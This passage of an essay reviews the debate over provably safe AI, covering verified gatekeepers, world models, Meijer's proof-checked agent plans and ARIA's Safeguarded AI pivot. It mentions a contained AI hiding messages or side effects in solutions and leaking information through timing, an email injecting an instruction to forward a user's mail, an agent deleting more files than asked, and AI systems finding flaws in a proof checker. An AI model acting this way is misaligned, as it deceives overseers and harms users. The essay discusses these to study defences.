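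Hatfield-Dodds also argues that a real guarantee would make monitoring the system pointless. This is unfair, because the guarantee depends on the world model, and the monitor checks whether that model still fits the world.

Dickson expects any real guarantees to cover only short periods. Ammann answers that this can be enough if a capable controller has a simple, trusted backup. Suppose a delivery drone's backup can land safely whenever the battery is above 10% and there is clear ground within 100 metres. The verifier then only has to check whether the drone will still meet both conditions after its next couple of moves, rather than predict the whole flight. If it won't, the verifier hands control to the backup. This is probably Ammann's strongest reply, but it works only where there is a safe fallback.

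Hatfield-Dodds considers a neural network's weights far too complicated to verify. Ammann and Omohundro largely agree for large models, and would instead verify a system's outputs before they take effect.

The critics also doubt that anyone can specify safety well enough. Ammann replies that a specification can list situations to avoid in one setting, without stating human preferences in general. Ammann also says the approach is meant to contain an advanced system while still getting useful work from it, not to guide the system's goals. Even complete success would therefore not certify that a system's goals match human values.

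A contained system might hide a message or a harmful side effect in a solution that meets the specification. To prevent this, Ammann would require a proof that the solution is the only acceptable one. The system could then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit of information. Sorting a list of numbers has only one acceptable solution, but designing a factory has more than one, so Ammann would also accept a limit on how much information the choice of solution can carry. A commenter points out that information could still leak through timing, as with Chlipala's email server, or through energy use.

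Proposals for DNA synthesis machines show that the choice of property affects both how hard a proof is and what it guarantees. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed machines that provably cannot make dangerous DNA. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a sequence safe for humans would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replies that they never proposed this. In their proposal, experts would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. This is far easier because the experts make the biological judgement outside the proof. Ammann suggests a more ambitious test, which would reject a virus if any of its proteins might help it enter a human cell. It would also reject some useful gene therapies, and it wouldn't catch a sequence that encodes a poison.

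Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. That could work for a machine people can inspect, but someone who uses an AI model over the internet would have to trust whoever inspects the developer's computers.

Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs, but thought modelling and specification were the hard parts, and that AI might already be too dangerous by the time it could help with them. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft models and find gaps in specifications, with people checking the results. AI has since become very good at proofs, as the formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem and CryptoProver's results show. In both cases people supplied the statements to prove, so these results don't settle the disagreement.

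Hatfield-Dodds expects verified software to do worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He also thinks AI tools won't remain just tools, because anyone can put one in a loop and let it act. Omohundro proposes that powerful AI systems accept only formal problems and return only solutions with proofs. Another commenter asks what share of economically valuable work could be done under this restriction, but nobody in the discussion gives an estimate.

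Ammann's weakest answer is to the objection about scope. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates discuss closed, well-understood settings when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but powerful general AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary. Ammann answers that many narrow applications, such as secure power grids and computer networks, would limit the damage a dangerous system could do. That is plausible, but these applications would protect against uncertified AI systems without certifying the systems themselves.

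### A proof before every action

Omohundro proposes putting a gatekeeper between an AI system and the world. The gatekeeper lets an action through only if it comes with a valid proof. In *Guardians of the Agents*, Meijer works out a version for agents that use software tools.

If a user asks an agent to summarise her emails, and one of them contains an instruction to forward everything to a stranger, the agent may obey, because language models don't reliably distinguish instructions from data. In Meijer's design, the model has to write a complete plan before it sees any email. The plan runs only if a checker confirms that it follows a policy, for example that nothing from the inbox can reach an outside address. The malicious email can't change the plan, because the model has already written it. If the instruction was hidden somewhere the model could read earlier, such as in a tool's description,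 the plan might include the forwarding step, but the checker would reject it.

Meijer also shows how this can go wrong. A user asks an agent to delete foo.txt and bar.txt, and the specification requires that neither file exist afterwards. The agent plans to delete every text file, since that takes only one step. The plan meets the specification. Meijer's remedy is to specify that the deletion tool leaves alone any file that doesn't match the pattern it receives. But this isn't enough, because the pattern "all text files" matches every text file, and the plan still removes the two that the user named. The user's request needs its own condition:

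every file except foo.txt and bar.txt exists afterwards if and only if it existed before.

With both conditions, the checker rejects the plan whenever another text file could be lost. Even an article about writing correct specifications can easily contain one that is slightly wrong.

Fixing the plan in advance also limits what an agent can do. It can't read an email and then decide what the email calls for, unless it writes a new plan, which the email might influence. Meijer says nobody has formally measured how much this affects an agent's usefulness. The proof covers where the summary goes, but not whether it is accurate.

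### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, was supposed to be the largest practical test of guaranteed safe AI. According to Ammann, who now directs it, the programme originally aimed to show that the most advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers.

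ARIA had been about to choose a team to develop specialised AI that would use the programme's tools. Dalrymple cancelled the selection because, as he explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. He had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be chosen. ARIA moved the £18 million for this work to the tools themselves, which help people and AI systems write models, specifications and proofs.

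Another reason, according to Ammann's 2026 plan, is that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure, which now run over the open internet. Power grids and medical devices are still listed for later work. The programme ends in late 2027, and in May 2026 ARIA still had money to allocate for applications.

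Dalrymple also hoped that AI companies would train their models with ARIA's tools, because a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests. That is probably still true, but AI systems found flaws in Lean the following summer, so developers would need to harden a checker before training a model against it.

ARIA cancelled the work before it began, and its stated reason was that AI was improving too quickly, not that the mathematics had failed. The change of plan therefore doesn't show whether guarantees about the physical world are feasible. Better AI makes proofs easier to produce, as even Dickson expected, but the dispute is over whether anyone can build a world model that is both reliable and useful. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because its specifications are more exact and HACMS has already shown that the approach can work. Those same advantages mean that a verified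 firewall would not settle the dispute about world models. A certified controller that ran a real power grid for several years would be a much better test.
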